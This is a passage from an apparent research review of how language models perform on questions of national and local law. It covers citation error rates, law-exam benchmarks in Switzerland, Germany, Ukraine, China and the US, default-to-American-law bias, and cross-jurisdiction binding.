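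In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) applied functionalism to Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, divided equally between housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed clues to the original place and put each problem to three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), naming each city in turn. Each model had to answer, cite a specific provision and summarise it. They asked every question ten times and kept the most frequent response, which gave 900 responses. Two qualified lawyers compared the summaries with the actual provisions.

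A minor error, such as citing the wrong subsection, left the summary mostly accurate. Any more serious mismatch was a major error. The table gives percentages. The last column excludes responses in which the model said no written law applied. The other columns include these responses as error-free.

| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, where the model cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 | 50 |
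| London | 55 | 37 | 61 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 | 68 |

The overall difference between cities is unlikely to be due to chance. Current models probably make fewer errors than the ones tested, so the ranking of cities is more informative than the error rates. The forum may also have favoured Los Angeles, since most of its users ask about American law. Even without place names, the problems they describe may be ones that American law addresses more directly.

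These rates bear more on the premise about authority than on the one about rules, because the lawyers graded how well each summary matched the cited provision. In one response about a deposit in Los Angeles, the model gave the correct 21-day limit but cited paragraph (g)(1) of the section instead of (h)(1). In another, about a defendant in Sydney who fled before a court date, it said the court could issue an arrest warrant. That is plausible, but the provision it cited concerns offenders who challenge the loss of their parole. Some advice may therefore have been right even when the citation did not support it.

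Only 0.5 percent of responses cited a law that did not exist. Checking that a statute is real would therefore catch almost none of these errors, so a user has to read the provision itself. Asking the question several times can also help, because the more often a model repeated exactly the same response, the less likely it was to contain an error (rank correlation −0.89).

A comparison within Sydney gives the clearest sign that local coverage matters. Models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times, and all of those responses contained at least a minor error. They cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act 33 times, with an error rate of 39 percent. Both are Australian laws written in English, but the employment law covers the whole country, while the tenancy law covers only New South Wales, the state of about 8 million people that includes Sydney. Curran and colleagues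 suggest that models have more text to learn from about the law of larger jurisdictions because more people write about it online.

Population cannot fully explain the errors, because English law covers more people than Californian law, yet the models made more errors about London. Housing was also the hardest subject overall, with an error rate of 65 percent across the three cities, so the models might have done badly on the tenancy act even if it came from a larger state. The way a place organises its law may also matter, since a few large codes may be easier for a model to cite than many separate statutes. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London.

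### Fill-in-the-blank tests of legal knowledge

The developers of the three commercial models do not disclose enough about their training text to settle the matter. The 2023 LegalLAMA tests covered encoders whose legal training text was public. In each question, the encoder must fill in a term or number hidden in a passage of English-language legal text. It gets 100 points for ranking the correct answer first, 50 for ranking it second and 33 for ranking it third. The table gives average scores for three encoders of similar size.

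| Legal text in the encoder's training | US legal terms | EU legal terms | European human rights terms | Sections of Canada's Criminal Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none (RoBERTa) | 47.1 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.8 |
| US court decisions | 66.7 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 18.4 |
| Statutes, cases and contracts from six legal systems | 66.4 | 63.1 | 81.3 | 50.6 |

The encoder trained on American decisions scored almost 20 points higher than RoBERTa on American terms, but less than one point higher on EU terms. Its developers trained it from scratch, so it also differed from RoBERTa in other ways. The encoder in the last row gives a cleaner comparison, because its developers started from RoBERTa and continued the pretraining on legal text. The score on Canada's Criminal Code more than tripled, although only about 0.4 percent of the legal text was Canadian. The developers did give the Canadian text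 extra weight in training.

All of these tests were in English, so translation cannot explain the differences. They measured whether an encoder could complete a familiar kind of document, which is much easier than advising someone. Still, they support the view that training on one English-speaking country's law gives a model little knowledge of another's, and that a modest amount of the right text can supply much of what is missing.

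### Recognising which law governs

A model may have learned the German rule for minors and still give a teenager in Germany the Californian one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out that a model has to infer which jurisdiction the user means before it can reason about that jurisdiction's law. Curran and colleagues named the city in every prompt, so their error rates do not include mistakes that come from having to guess the jurisdiction.

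It is doubtful that a model will recognise which law applies, because users often don't say where they live, the language of the question is a weak clue, and tuned models tend to fall back on American law.

Even a user's address may not determine which law applies. If a teenager in Munich buys the membership from a company in California, the contract may say that Californian law applies. Each country has its own rules for deciding whether such a clause is effective and when to apply foreign law. A model therefore needs some local legal knowledge, not just better German or better reasoning, to decide which law to apply.

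## General models on national law exams

A general model taking a law exam doesn't have to work out which country's law applies, so its score suggests how well it would do for a user who always named the country. Some recent tests also compare foreign models with domestic ones.

### Swiss exams in German and English

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,841 essay and 4,696 multiple-choice questions made from 340 University of Zurich exams. The exams date from 2016 to 2023 and come from 116 courses, mostly on Swiss law but also on European and international law. For the essays, the prompt names the course and tells the model to assume that Swiss law applies unless the question indicates otherwise.

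Three language models mark each essay against the professor's reference answer, and the lowest mark counts. This limits the effect of models' tendency to overrate their own answers. The table gives average marks out of 100 for some of the 35 models.

| Model | Developer's country | Essay score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 67.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 62.8 |
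| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | China | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | United States | 41.3 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Switzerland | 34.7 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | Switzerland | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | United States | 10.0 |

The best model was a foreign general-purpose model, which scored 35.5 points higher than Switzerland's own model, Apertus. Among open models of equal size, Llama beat Apertus by 6.6 points at 70 billion parameters, but the smaller Apertus scored more than twice as high as the smaller Llama. Apertus 1.5, whose training data placed more emphasis on law, came out later.

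Every group of models did better in English than in German, and small models had the largest gap. On a set of 385 four-option questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.2 percent correctly in English and 64.9 percent in German. But the English and German questions come from different exams and are not translations of each other. The English questions are probably the same as those from interdisciplinary courses, because Gemini's scores on the two are identical with both four options and 32. If so, the gap on this set could come entirely from the subject rather than the language.

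The full collection has a similar problem, because models did better on international law than on Swiss law. Comparing the languages on Swiss law alone would be fairer. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training large models further for national use, counts 619 English questions in LEXam's four-option set of 1,655, but only 140 questions on international law across both languages. At least 479 of the English questions must therefore be about Swiss law, which is enough for such a comparison. For small models, at least some of the gap comes from language, since Fan and colleagues found that some of them mixed languages and wrote incoherent answers.

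Newer models have done better on the multiple-choice questions. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), GPT-5.6 answered 80.8 percent of the four-option questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 64.2 percent. Sonnet would probably have scored higher if it had reasoned first, but the prompt asked for a single letter and Sonnet gave only that. On another law exam in the same study, asking Sonnet to reason step by step raised its score from 73.8 to 80.5 percent.

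These scores have no official pass mark because Fan and colleagues rearranged the original questions. They gave 30 of the four-option questions on Swiss law to a bachelor's student, who answered 60 percent correctly, and a doctoral-level lawyer, who answered 80 percent correctly. GPT-5.6 therefore did about as well as the lawyer, but with only 30 questions, chance could move the lawyer's score by about 14 points either way.

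Scores are much lower on a version with 16 options, where GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 both got about 52 percent. Much of the drop comes from the format, in which each question lists several statements and the options are combinations of them, such as "i and iii". With four statements, the 16 options cover every possible combination, so the model has to judge all four correctly. A model that judged each statement correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would score 52 percent.

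### The same tasks in five countries' courts

LEXam mostly covers one country, so it provides little evidence on whether models perform better on some countries' law than on others'. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares countries using court decisions instead of exams. Nine models were given decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania in the original languages, with tasks that included identifying the type of court, the form of the decision and the subject of the case. The correct answers came from the courts' registries.

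No model was best overall. Only two of the twelve usable combinations of task and country had a clear winner, and it was a different model each time. The study did not include any GPT or Gemini models.

Many of the answers were in the text. A decision of France's Cour de cassation, for example, opens with the name of the court. A simple program that searched for the possible answers identified the form of 96 percent of the Dutch decisions. There were only two forms, so always choosing the same one would have been right half the time. When Ovcharov masked the answers in the text, the accuracy of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters fell from 99.8 to 52.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly changed, so the strongest models may not depend on such clues.

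An earlier version of the benchmark also marked correct Czech answers as wrong because the scoring program did not handle accented letters. Scores on one Czech task ranged from 0.3 to 74.8 percent before the correction and from 69.8 to 93.1 percent after it. A large gap between languages can therefore come from a scoring error.

Ovcharov tested transfer between legal systems by putting three worked examples in each prompt, either from the same country as the decision or from Ukraine. On the task of naming the type of court, the Ukrainian examples lowered accuracy by 13.8 points for Polish decisions but by only 0.2 points for Lithuanian ones. Polish is much closer to Ukrainian than Lithuanian is, but Lithuania's four types of court match Ukraine's four, while Poland's six do not. A similar court system may therefore help more than a similar language, though the experiment covered only five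 countries and two tasks, which is too few to be sure.

The benchmark cannot rank countries by how well models perform on their law, because the decisions come from different kinds of courts. The Czech decisions used for judgment form, for instance, all come from the Constitutional Court. The benchmark also cannot compare legal traditions, since all the countries have civil-law systems.

### Exams in Germany, Ukraine, China and the United States

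The German state examination requires long written opinions on complex cases. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 models on 81 practice cases in public law from a preparation course at the University of Passau. The case descriptions are about 900 words long and cite almost no law. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 provisions, more than a third of them from state rather than federal law.

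Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 76.4 out of 100. No open model scored above 43.8, including both German entries. These were Soofi-S-Isar, a general model from a German consortium, and SteuerLLM, which was adapted to German tax law. Opus 5, a foreign general model, was therefore more than 32 points ahead of both. The comparison is not quite even, because Opus 5 ran inside an agent program while the others answered directly, and SteuerLLM was built for a different area of law.

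Ukraine publishes the questions and answers for its written test of candidates for appeal court judgeships. Ovcharov collected 11,990 four-option questions from it and tested 13 models on a sample of 600. GPT-5.6 answered about 96 percent correctly. None of the models was Ukrainian, so the results don't show whether a domestic model would do as well. Ukrainian makes up only about 0.5 percent of mC4, a large multilingual web corpus, so a foreign model can apparently learn a good deal of a country's law even when little of the web is in that country's language.

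Chinese researchers have built tests that measure legal abilities separately. LawBench (2023) has about 10,000 questions that test whether a model can memorise, understand or apply the law. LexEval (2024) has more than 14,000 questions and also covers judging whether a rule is relevant, drafting documents and legal ethics. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, consider LexEval the most comprehensive test of whether models' legal answers are correct. They warn that exam scores are not enough, because a model can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning.

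*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses open-ended questions, 176 in the style of China's judicial exam and 473 from legal consultations. Legal experts wrote 12,337 specific criteria, each worth a set number of points, and another model checked whether the answers met them. General models did better than most legal ones. The best legal model, LegalOne-8B, earned 65.1 percent of the points, a good result for its size.

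Eleven of the 13 general models in that test were Chinese. China can therefore choose between strong general models of its own and specialised legal ones, while no domestic model ranked near the top in the Swiss and German tests. Two of the five legal models belong to SaulLM, a family built mainly for law in English, so their results are weak evidence of how well models trained on Chinese law perform.

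American exams should suit English-dominant models best. Professors at the University of Maryland's law school graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students, and it earned grades from A+ to B. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that when they repeated the experiment a year later with GPT-5.5, it did no better and may have done worse. This may be partly because an A+ leaves no room for improvement, though the lower grades left some.

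### Answering without the question

The Ukrainian scores partly reflect how the options are written. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option, "perform minor everyday transactions", uses the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, while a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". A model that recognises the code's wording can pick the right option even without the question.

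To measure this, Ovcharov showed models the options but hid the question. Ovcharov first removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the remaining questions and on LEXam's four-option set. The Ukrainian scores with the question shown come from a sample of 400.

| Model | Ukraine, question shown | Ukraine, question hidden | LEXam, question shown | LEXam, question hidden |
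|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8 | 51.5 | 80.8 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 64.2 | 22.8 |

Shown only the answer options, GPT-5.6 still correctly answered half of the Ukrainian questions left after filtering and 78.9 percent of those Ovcharov had removed. On LEXam, neither model did better than guessing, because an option such as "i and iii" means nothing without the statements it refers to. LEXam's multiple-choice scores are therefore better evidence that a model used the question.

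The scores with the question hidden are still some evidence of local knowledge, because a model usually needs to have learned some Ukrainian law to tell it from a plausible invention, and most of the other models did no better than chance on the filtered questions. However, clients' questions don't come with four possible answers, one of them in the wording of the code.

### How reliable the marking is

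Essays are closer to legal work but harder to mark. When three Swiss legal experts marked the same 50 LEXam answers, their marks differed by about two points out of ten on average. Fan and colleagues then compared the marks from the panel of three models with each expert's marks, using the average of the other two experts as the standard. The panel was closer to that average than the expert was on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

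This supports the panel less strongly than it first appears to, because the experts disagreed so much that matching them was not very hard. In the same test, a marker who gave every answer three out of ten would have done about as well as an expert half the time, although the panel did clearly better than such a marker.

A model used as the only grader can also favour its own essays. Qwen3-32B gave its own essays an average of 56.7, compared with 45.6 from GPT-4o and 44.9 from DeepSeek-V3. Taking the lowest mark for each essay lowered the average to 40.0.

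German examiners also disagree about grades. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers regraded the same law exam answers on the official scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for one answer differed by 6.5 points on average, which is more than the 4 points a student needs to pass. Opus 5's score of 76.4 is on a different scale, which measures how well an essay matches the model solution, so it can't be converted into an official grade.

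Marking with several models seems to work better than marking with one. *GradeLegal* (2026) compared the marks of 27 models with those of German examiners and found that a group of models agreed with the examiners more closely than any single model. Agreement was much higher in public law than in criminal law, so the results support using models to mark the Passau cases but not necessarily other parts of the state examination. The paper on OAB-Bench, a test with 105 questions from the Brazilian bar exam, also reports that a leading model's marks correlated strongly with those of human examiners.

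### Knowing a statute and applying it

A model can write a poor essay because it does not know the statute or because it applies the statute badly. Zubaer and colleagues tried to separate these causes by also asking the 32 models to recite German statutory provisions from memory. Models that more accurately recited the provisions cited most often in the solutions also wrote better essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

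Missing legal text seems to explain only a small part of the weak models' low scores. Giving seven models every available provision that the model solution cites raised their scores by only 2 to 6 points. Provisions found by an ordinary search added at most 4.1 points, and for three of the seven models no search method made a significant difference.

Missing statutes therefore explain little of the gap of more than 30 points between Opus 5 and the best open model. The correlation more likely arises because models that have learned more German law have also learned how German lawyers interpret and argue from it, or because stronger models are better at both tasks. A ministry that gives a weak model the text of its statutes should expect only a small improvement on questions that need a full legal argument.

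Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, conclude from earlier tests that models are far more reliable at legal knowledge than at legal inference. In their pilot test on the human right to water, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored only about 50 to 57 percent. The test covers international law, so unfamiliarity with one country's rules cannot explain the low scores.

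### Leaked questions and changed laws

A model's training data may have included an exam and its answers. The LEXam exams come from a public website, and the Ukrainian questions have been public with their answers since July 2024. Ovcharov tested for memorisation by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model cannot derive their exact wording from the law.

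Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 percent, so both had probably seen some of the exam. But when shown only the options, they did no better on those questions than on others. Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain their success at guessing from the options, though the check did not include GPT-5.6 or measure how memorisation affects ordinary scores.

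Zubaer and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping the Passau cases private. They also compared each essay with the model solution for its case and with solutions for other cases. The longest run of words an essay shared with a solution was typically seven for its own case and five for other cases, so the models had almost certainly not memorised the solutions.

Older exams have the opposite problem, because a model that knows the current law can lose marks. A sample question in *LEXam* concerns a contract between two Swiss residents and one French resident. It asks whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act governs their arbitration clause when one Swiss resident brings a claim against the other. The professor's answer is no, because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had held that only the residence of the parties to the proceedings matters, and both live in Switzerland.

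Since January 2021, however, the test in Article 176 of the Act has applied to the parties to the arbitration agreement, one of whom lives in France, so the correct answer on that point is now the opposite. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model answers may be outdated, and record the year of each exam so that others can find the affected questions.

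## Answers that apply the wrong country's law

Law exams specify which country's law applies, but people who ask a chatbot about a deposit or a dismissal often don't, so the model may apply the wrong country's law. When a question mentions several countries, a model can also recall every rule correctly but attribute one to the wrong country.

If the 16-year-old who bought an online membership lives in Munich but doesn't say so, the model may reply with the Californian rule, under which the contract stands until the minor cancels it. A company that sells the membership in China, California and Germany might ask about all three, and the model could state the rules correctly but swap the Chinese and Californian ones. Avoiding this swap requires jurisdiction binding, which means assigning each legal conclusion to the legal system it comes from. Asking where the user lives could prevent the mistake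 about Munich but not the swap, since the company has already named the jurisdictions.

### Questions that name no country

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", with no clue to the country. They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models in English and Mandarin Chinese. Each model received each prompt three times in each language: with no instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses with the country whose rules each one assumed. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83 percent.

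The table shows the percentage of responses that assumed each country's rules. The last column covers responses that compared several countries or stayed general.

| Instruction | Developers | Language of the prompt | United States | China | Another country | No single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| None | American | Chinese | 1 | 43 | 0 | 56 |
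| None | Chinese | English | 16 | 8 | 2 | 74 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1 | 62 | 1 | 37 |
| Give one answer | American | English | 70 | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| Give one answer | American | Chinese | 0 | 59 | 1 | 40 |
| Give one answer | Chinese | English | 81 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Give one answer | Chinese | Chinese | 6 | 46 | 1 | 47 |

When the models had to give one answer, 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts assumed US law, and 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. All seven models showed this tendency under every instruction. With English prompts, the Chinese models assumed US law less often than the American models when given no instruction, but more often when they had to give one answer, so the developer's home country alone cannot explain which country's law a model assumes by default.

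Asking for a single answer had a much larger effect in English than in Chinese. Without that request, about 24 percent of responses to English prompts assumed US law, while 51 percent of responses to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. The request raised the Chinese figure by only two points. A Mandarin speaker in Singapore or Hamburg is therefore likely to get mainland Chinese rules even without asking for a single answer.

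These percentages are not error rates, because the assumed country may be the right one. Someone who asks about pensions in Chinese may well live in China, and an answer about the United States suits an American. Wang and Suresh did not estimate how often the assumed country would be wrong. Their prompts also resemble encyclopedia headings more than questions from users, who may reveal their country by mentioning a currency or a government agency. On the other hand, the labels treat the United States as one jurisdiction, so they would not show when an answer gave a Texan California law.

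### Other languages and real questions

Mor-Lan and colleagues' study of 12 languages, described earlier, found that models often add an American answer to the local one, and sometimes give only the American one. The effect looks small for law. The average bias was 0.05 on the three questions the researchers classed as legal, which were about jaywalking, pepper spray and paid holidays, compared with 0.30 on questions about the state and country.

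This is less reassuring than it sounds, because two of the three legal questions have yes-or-no answers and 54 percent of the correct local answers matched the American one, so bias would be hard to detect. Several of the questions about the state and country are also legal ones, such as those on the drinking age, the minimum age for a driving licence and the length of parental leave.

Models also favour some countries over others with the same language. One model, asked in Spanish for the emergency number, replied "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain. Across the 32 models, answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and France came up more often than they would if spread evenly, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Haiti and Mali came up less often. The logarithm of a country's number of speakers accounted for 41 percent of the variation. A model with no American bias could therefore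 still give Mexican law to a Bolivian who asks in Spanish.

Models also assume an American setting when answering real users' questions, though less often. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots and used them to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1. An answer failed if the question gave no clue to the country but the answer relied on American laws, institutions or dollar amounts without saying so. About 9 percent of answers failed without web search and 13 percent with it. Searching did not correct the American default overall, perhaps because a search that names no country returns many American pages.

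Only 247 of the questions were about law. Many of the others, such as those about food or relationships, have the same answer everywhere, so the failure rate for legal questions alone is probably higher. But these failures are hard to judge. Two annotators who labelled a sample reached a kappa of only 0.40 on this criterion, even after discussing their disagreements. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

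Chatbots also seldom seem to wait for a location before giving advice. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, gave 23 chatbots descriptions of people's situations from 65 American court cases, with and without the person's location. Overall, 58 percent of responses contained advice specific enough that American courts would reserve it for lawyers. Stating the location made such advice more common in 21 of the 23 models, but the median increase was only 4.4 percentage points.

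Lawyers who reviewed some of the conversations criticised the chatbots for failing to ask for essential facts. When asked whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as a resignation, GPT-5.5 Pro began its answer with "Assuming you're in California". It stated its assumption, so a user in Ohio could at least see that it was wrong.

### Three countries in one question

Yang and colleagues built *CROSSLEX*, the source of the teenager's contract, to test how a model handles several legal systems at once. It has 6,149 questions on 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue, the researchers wrote seven sets of facts that fit any country, then asked about them in three formats.

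In a single-country question, the model gives the outcome in China, California or Germany. A combination question offers several sets of outcomes, each with one outcome per country, and the model picks the correct set. A matching question lists possible outcomes, and the model must match all three countries to the right ones. The model must also cite the supporting law in every format.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, after the slash, a citation F1 score out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's citations that are correct with the share of the expected citations that the model gave.

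| Model | Single country | Combination | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 / 60.0 | 98.1 / 39.3 | 43.7 / 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 / 60.6 | 98.7 / 52.1 | 86.9 / 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 / 46.1 | 99.1 / 49.7 | 40.5 / 24.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 97.8 / 60.6 | 99.6 / 49.8 | 71.8 / 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 / 67.9 | 99.1 / 46.5 | 62.7 / 50.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 96.1 / 52.2 | 97.0 / 29.7 | 27.6 / 25.8 |
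| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 80.5 / 50.3 | 89.2 / 24.6 | 12.1 / 18.7 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two columns partly reflect how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. A Qwen model drafted them, and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them without seeing the answer key. The researchers kept a question only if all three models agreed on the answer and cited acceptable law, and legally trained reviewers checked the remaining questions. This removes badly written questions, but it also removes any hard enough to make strong models disagree. The scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably the most inflated, because their predecessors helped choose the questions.

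### Whether the matching scores measure binding

Yang and colleagues attribute the low matching scores to a "binding gap", in which models identify plausible conclusions but assign them to the wrong legal systems. This explanation is doubtful for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The matching questions went through the same filter, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had agreed on the answers. It would be strange if the newer versions could no longer answer more than half of them.

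GPT-5.6's mistakes also tended to fall on the same questions. It assigned the right outcome to China in 48 percent of questions, to California in 47 percent and to Germany in 51 percent, and got all three right in 44 percent. If these figures cover the same questions, it got all three jurisdictions wrong in at least 42 percent of them. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored higher on California, at 65 percent, although it did worse than GPT-5.6 when asked about Californian law alone.

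The citation scores support the same conclusion. They do not depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that only swapped two countries should cite about as well on matching questions as on combination questions. Claude did, with 51.5 on matching questions and 52.1 on combination questions. GPT-5.6's score fell by about half, from 39.3 on combination questions to 18.7 on matching questions, and so did Gemini's. One likely explanation is that these two models left many matching questions unanswered or answered them in a form that the scoring program could not read.

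The results for Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2 are better evidence that binding is difficult, because these models' citation scores did not drop. Claude got about one matching question in eight wrong, Qwen more than a quarter and GLM more than a third, although all three were almost perfect on single-country questions. All three made the most matching errors on China, which was not the hardest country for any of them on single-country questions. Gaps in legal knowledge therefore cannot fully explain the errors.

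The combination questions hide this weakness because a model can answer them by elimination. If it identifies the German outcome in a set as wrong, it can reject the whole set without working out the Chinese and Californian outcomes. A lawyer comparing three legal systems has no list of combinations to choose from, so the matching questions are closer to real use.

### Small models on German law

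On questions that named one country, the small models were nearly as accurate as the large ones about Chinese law but much less accurate about German law. The table shows the percentage of these questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 |
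| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 94.8 | 90.9 | 61.0 |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 85.7 | 88.3 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 98.7 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 |

Judging from the percentages, each country had about 77 questions, so chance could move a score near 60 percent by about 11 points either way. The four smallest models in the table scored 23 to 38 points lower on Germany than on China, differences too large to be due to chance alone.

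Size is not the only cause. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is large but still missed more than a quarter of the German questions, while Llama, which Meta trained mostly on English, missed only 4 percent. All the small models tested come from Chinese developers, so the pattern may partly reflect how much Chinese text they were trained on, and a small American or European model might have different gaps. The newer Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 91.8 percent on Germany. Its overall score is lower than its scores for the other two countries and lower than the average for all three, so the country figures may leave out some questions. A good average across countries is not enough for a German ministry that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

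### Citations, search and fine-tuning

To measure how often a model gives both a correct answer and the law behind it, Yang and colleagues used

grounded score = average of (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × citation score

GPT-5.6 answered 99.6 percent of single-country questions correctly, but its grounded score on them was only 59.8. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average across the three formats, at 52.1, compared with 38.2 for GPT-5.6.

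The citation scoring may be somewhat harsh. The filter kept only questions for which Gemini 3 Pro cited acceptable law, yet its successor scored only 46.1 on single-country questions. Perhaps the filter accepted any suitable authority, while the score falls if a model omits one of several.

Letting a model look up the law can help, but the model still has to connect the right statute to the right conclusion. Yang and colleagues added a search program that identified the country in the question, searched that country's laws for passages that shared words with the question, and gave those passages to the model. This improved the choice of answer in some settings but raised the grounded score only a little. Supplying statutes had also helped only slightly with the German practice exams.

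Fine-tuning helped much more. After training on the benchmark's own training questions with LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method, several small models gave substantially better citations, and their answers stayed accurate. Some came close to much larger commercial models on the grounded score, and a few scored higher.

But the training and test questions covered the same issues. Each issue had seven sets of facts, which Yang and colleagues divided between training and test, with no set appearing in both. A fine-tuned model had therefore usually practised on the same rule, with the same citation, under slightly different facts. The gain shows that a small model can learn which laws govern 55 known issues in three places, but it is weak evidence that the model would cite correctly on a new issue. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by keeping some issues out of training.

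### Where the errors come from

Training text is the most natural explanation for the American default. American and Chinese models both show this default in English, and developers in both countries use English-language web text, which includes a great deal of American material. However, Wang and Suresh note that their test cannot separate the effect of this text from that of post-training, the wording of the translations, or hidden instructions that companies add to their services.

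Post-training seems to contribute to the American bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions and found that the tuned versions offered more possible answers per question. The more answers tuning added, the more the American bias grew, with a correlation of 0.95. Tuning seems to teach models to be helpful by covering several countries, and they usually add the United States.

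*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the only one of these studies that changed the training itself. It trained small models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. Some models were trained on articles with a header giving the web address, country and continent, and others on the same articles without the header. The test had 1,700 questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", each with different answers in two countries. The study told the model which country was meant and counted how often its preference switched so that it was right for both countries.

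| Model size | Trained without headers | Trained with headers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The rate is zero if the prompt does not name the country, because the model gets the same question twice. Naming the country made the biggest difference, followed by model size, and the headers added only two or three points. Each setting had only one training run, so some of that gain could be chance. Leaving a continent's articles out of the training data made the model worse at predicting news from there, with or without headers.

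These were small models answering news questions, so the exact rates are weak evidence about how current chatbots handle the law. But the experiment supports the idea that a model can learn competing local facts without learning when each one applies. It also suggests that anyone training a model on domestic text could easily improve it by keeping the web addresses that developers often strip out, since the address alone provided most of the benefit.

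Prompting and question format also affect the answer, as the demand for a single answer and the matching questions showed. If a company instructs its chatbot to be brief, the chatbot may name one country's law when it would otherwise have compared several.

### What asking for the location would fix

If a model has learned the local rule but assumes the wrong country, asking the user for their location should solve most of the problem. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions in English that named the culture with questions in the local language that did not. Naming the culture brought out local knowledge that the local language alone did not, but it also made the answers more stereotyped. Stereotyping matters less for questions about notice periods than for questions about customs.

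Models still sometimes gave American answers when Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country named. Among models that answered more than 70 percent correctly, the more accurate ones made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers.

Asking about one country at a time may also reduce binding errors. On single-country questions, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 98.7 percent of the time for China and California and 97.4 percent for Germany. If those errors are independent, it would answer all three questions correctly about 95 percent of the time, compared with 86.9 percent for a matching question. This is a rough estimate because the formats differ in difficulty, but a company comparing three countries would probably do better to ask about each one separately.

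Stating a location in the prompt does not help if the model never learned the local rule. Curran and colleagues named the city in every prompt, so the errors they reported, described earlier, did not come from a missing location. A location is also not enough to determine which law governs a contract with a company abroad.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location when the answer depends on it, or say at the start which country it has assumed. They acknowledge that frequent questions would be tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. They leave it to later work to test whether users notice when the chatbot says which country it has assumed. In a federal country, the chatbot would also have to ask for the state, since a tenant in Sydney needs the law of New South Wales.

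## Training on domestic legal text

Developers can try to teach a model local rules it has never learned by training it on domestic statutes and court decisions. As with general text, they can adapt an existing model or start from scratch, but legal text is scarcer, and some of it describes law that has since changed. Encoders allow the most direct comparisons of these approaches because a single team has the resources to train several versions.

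### Indian court decisions

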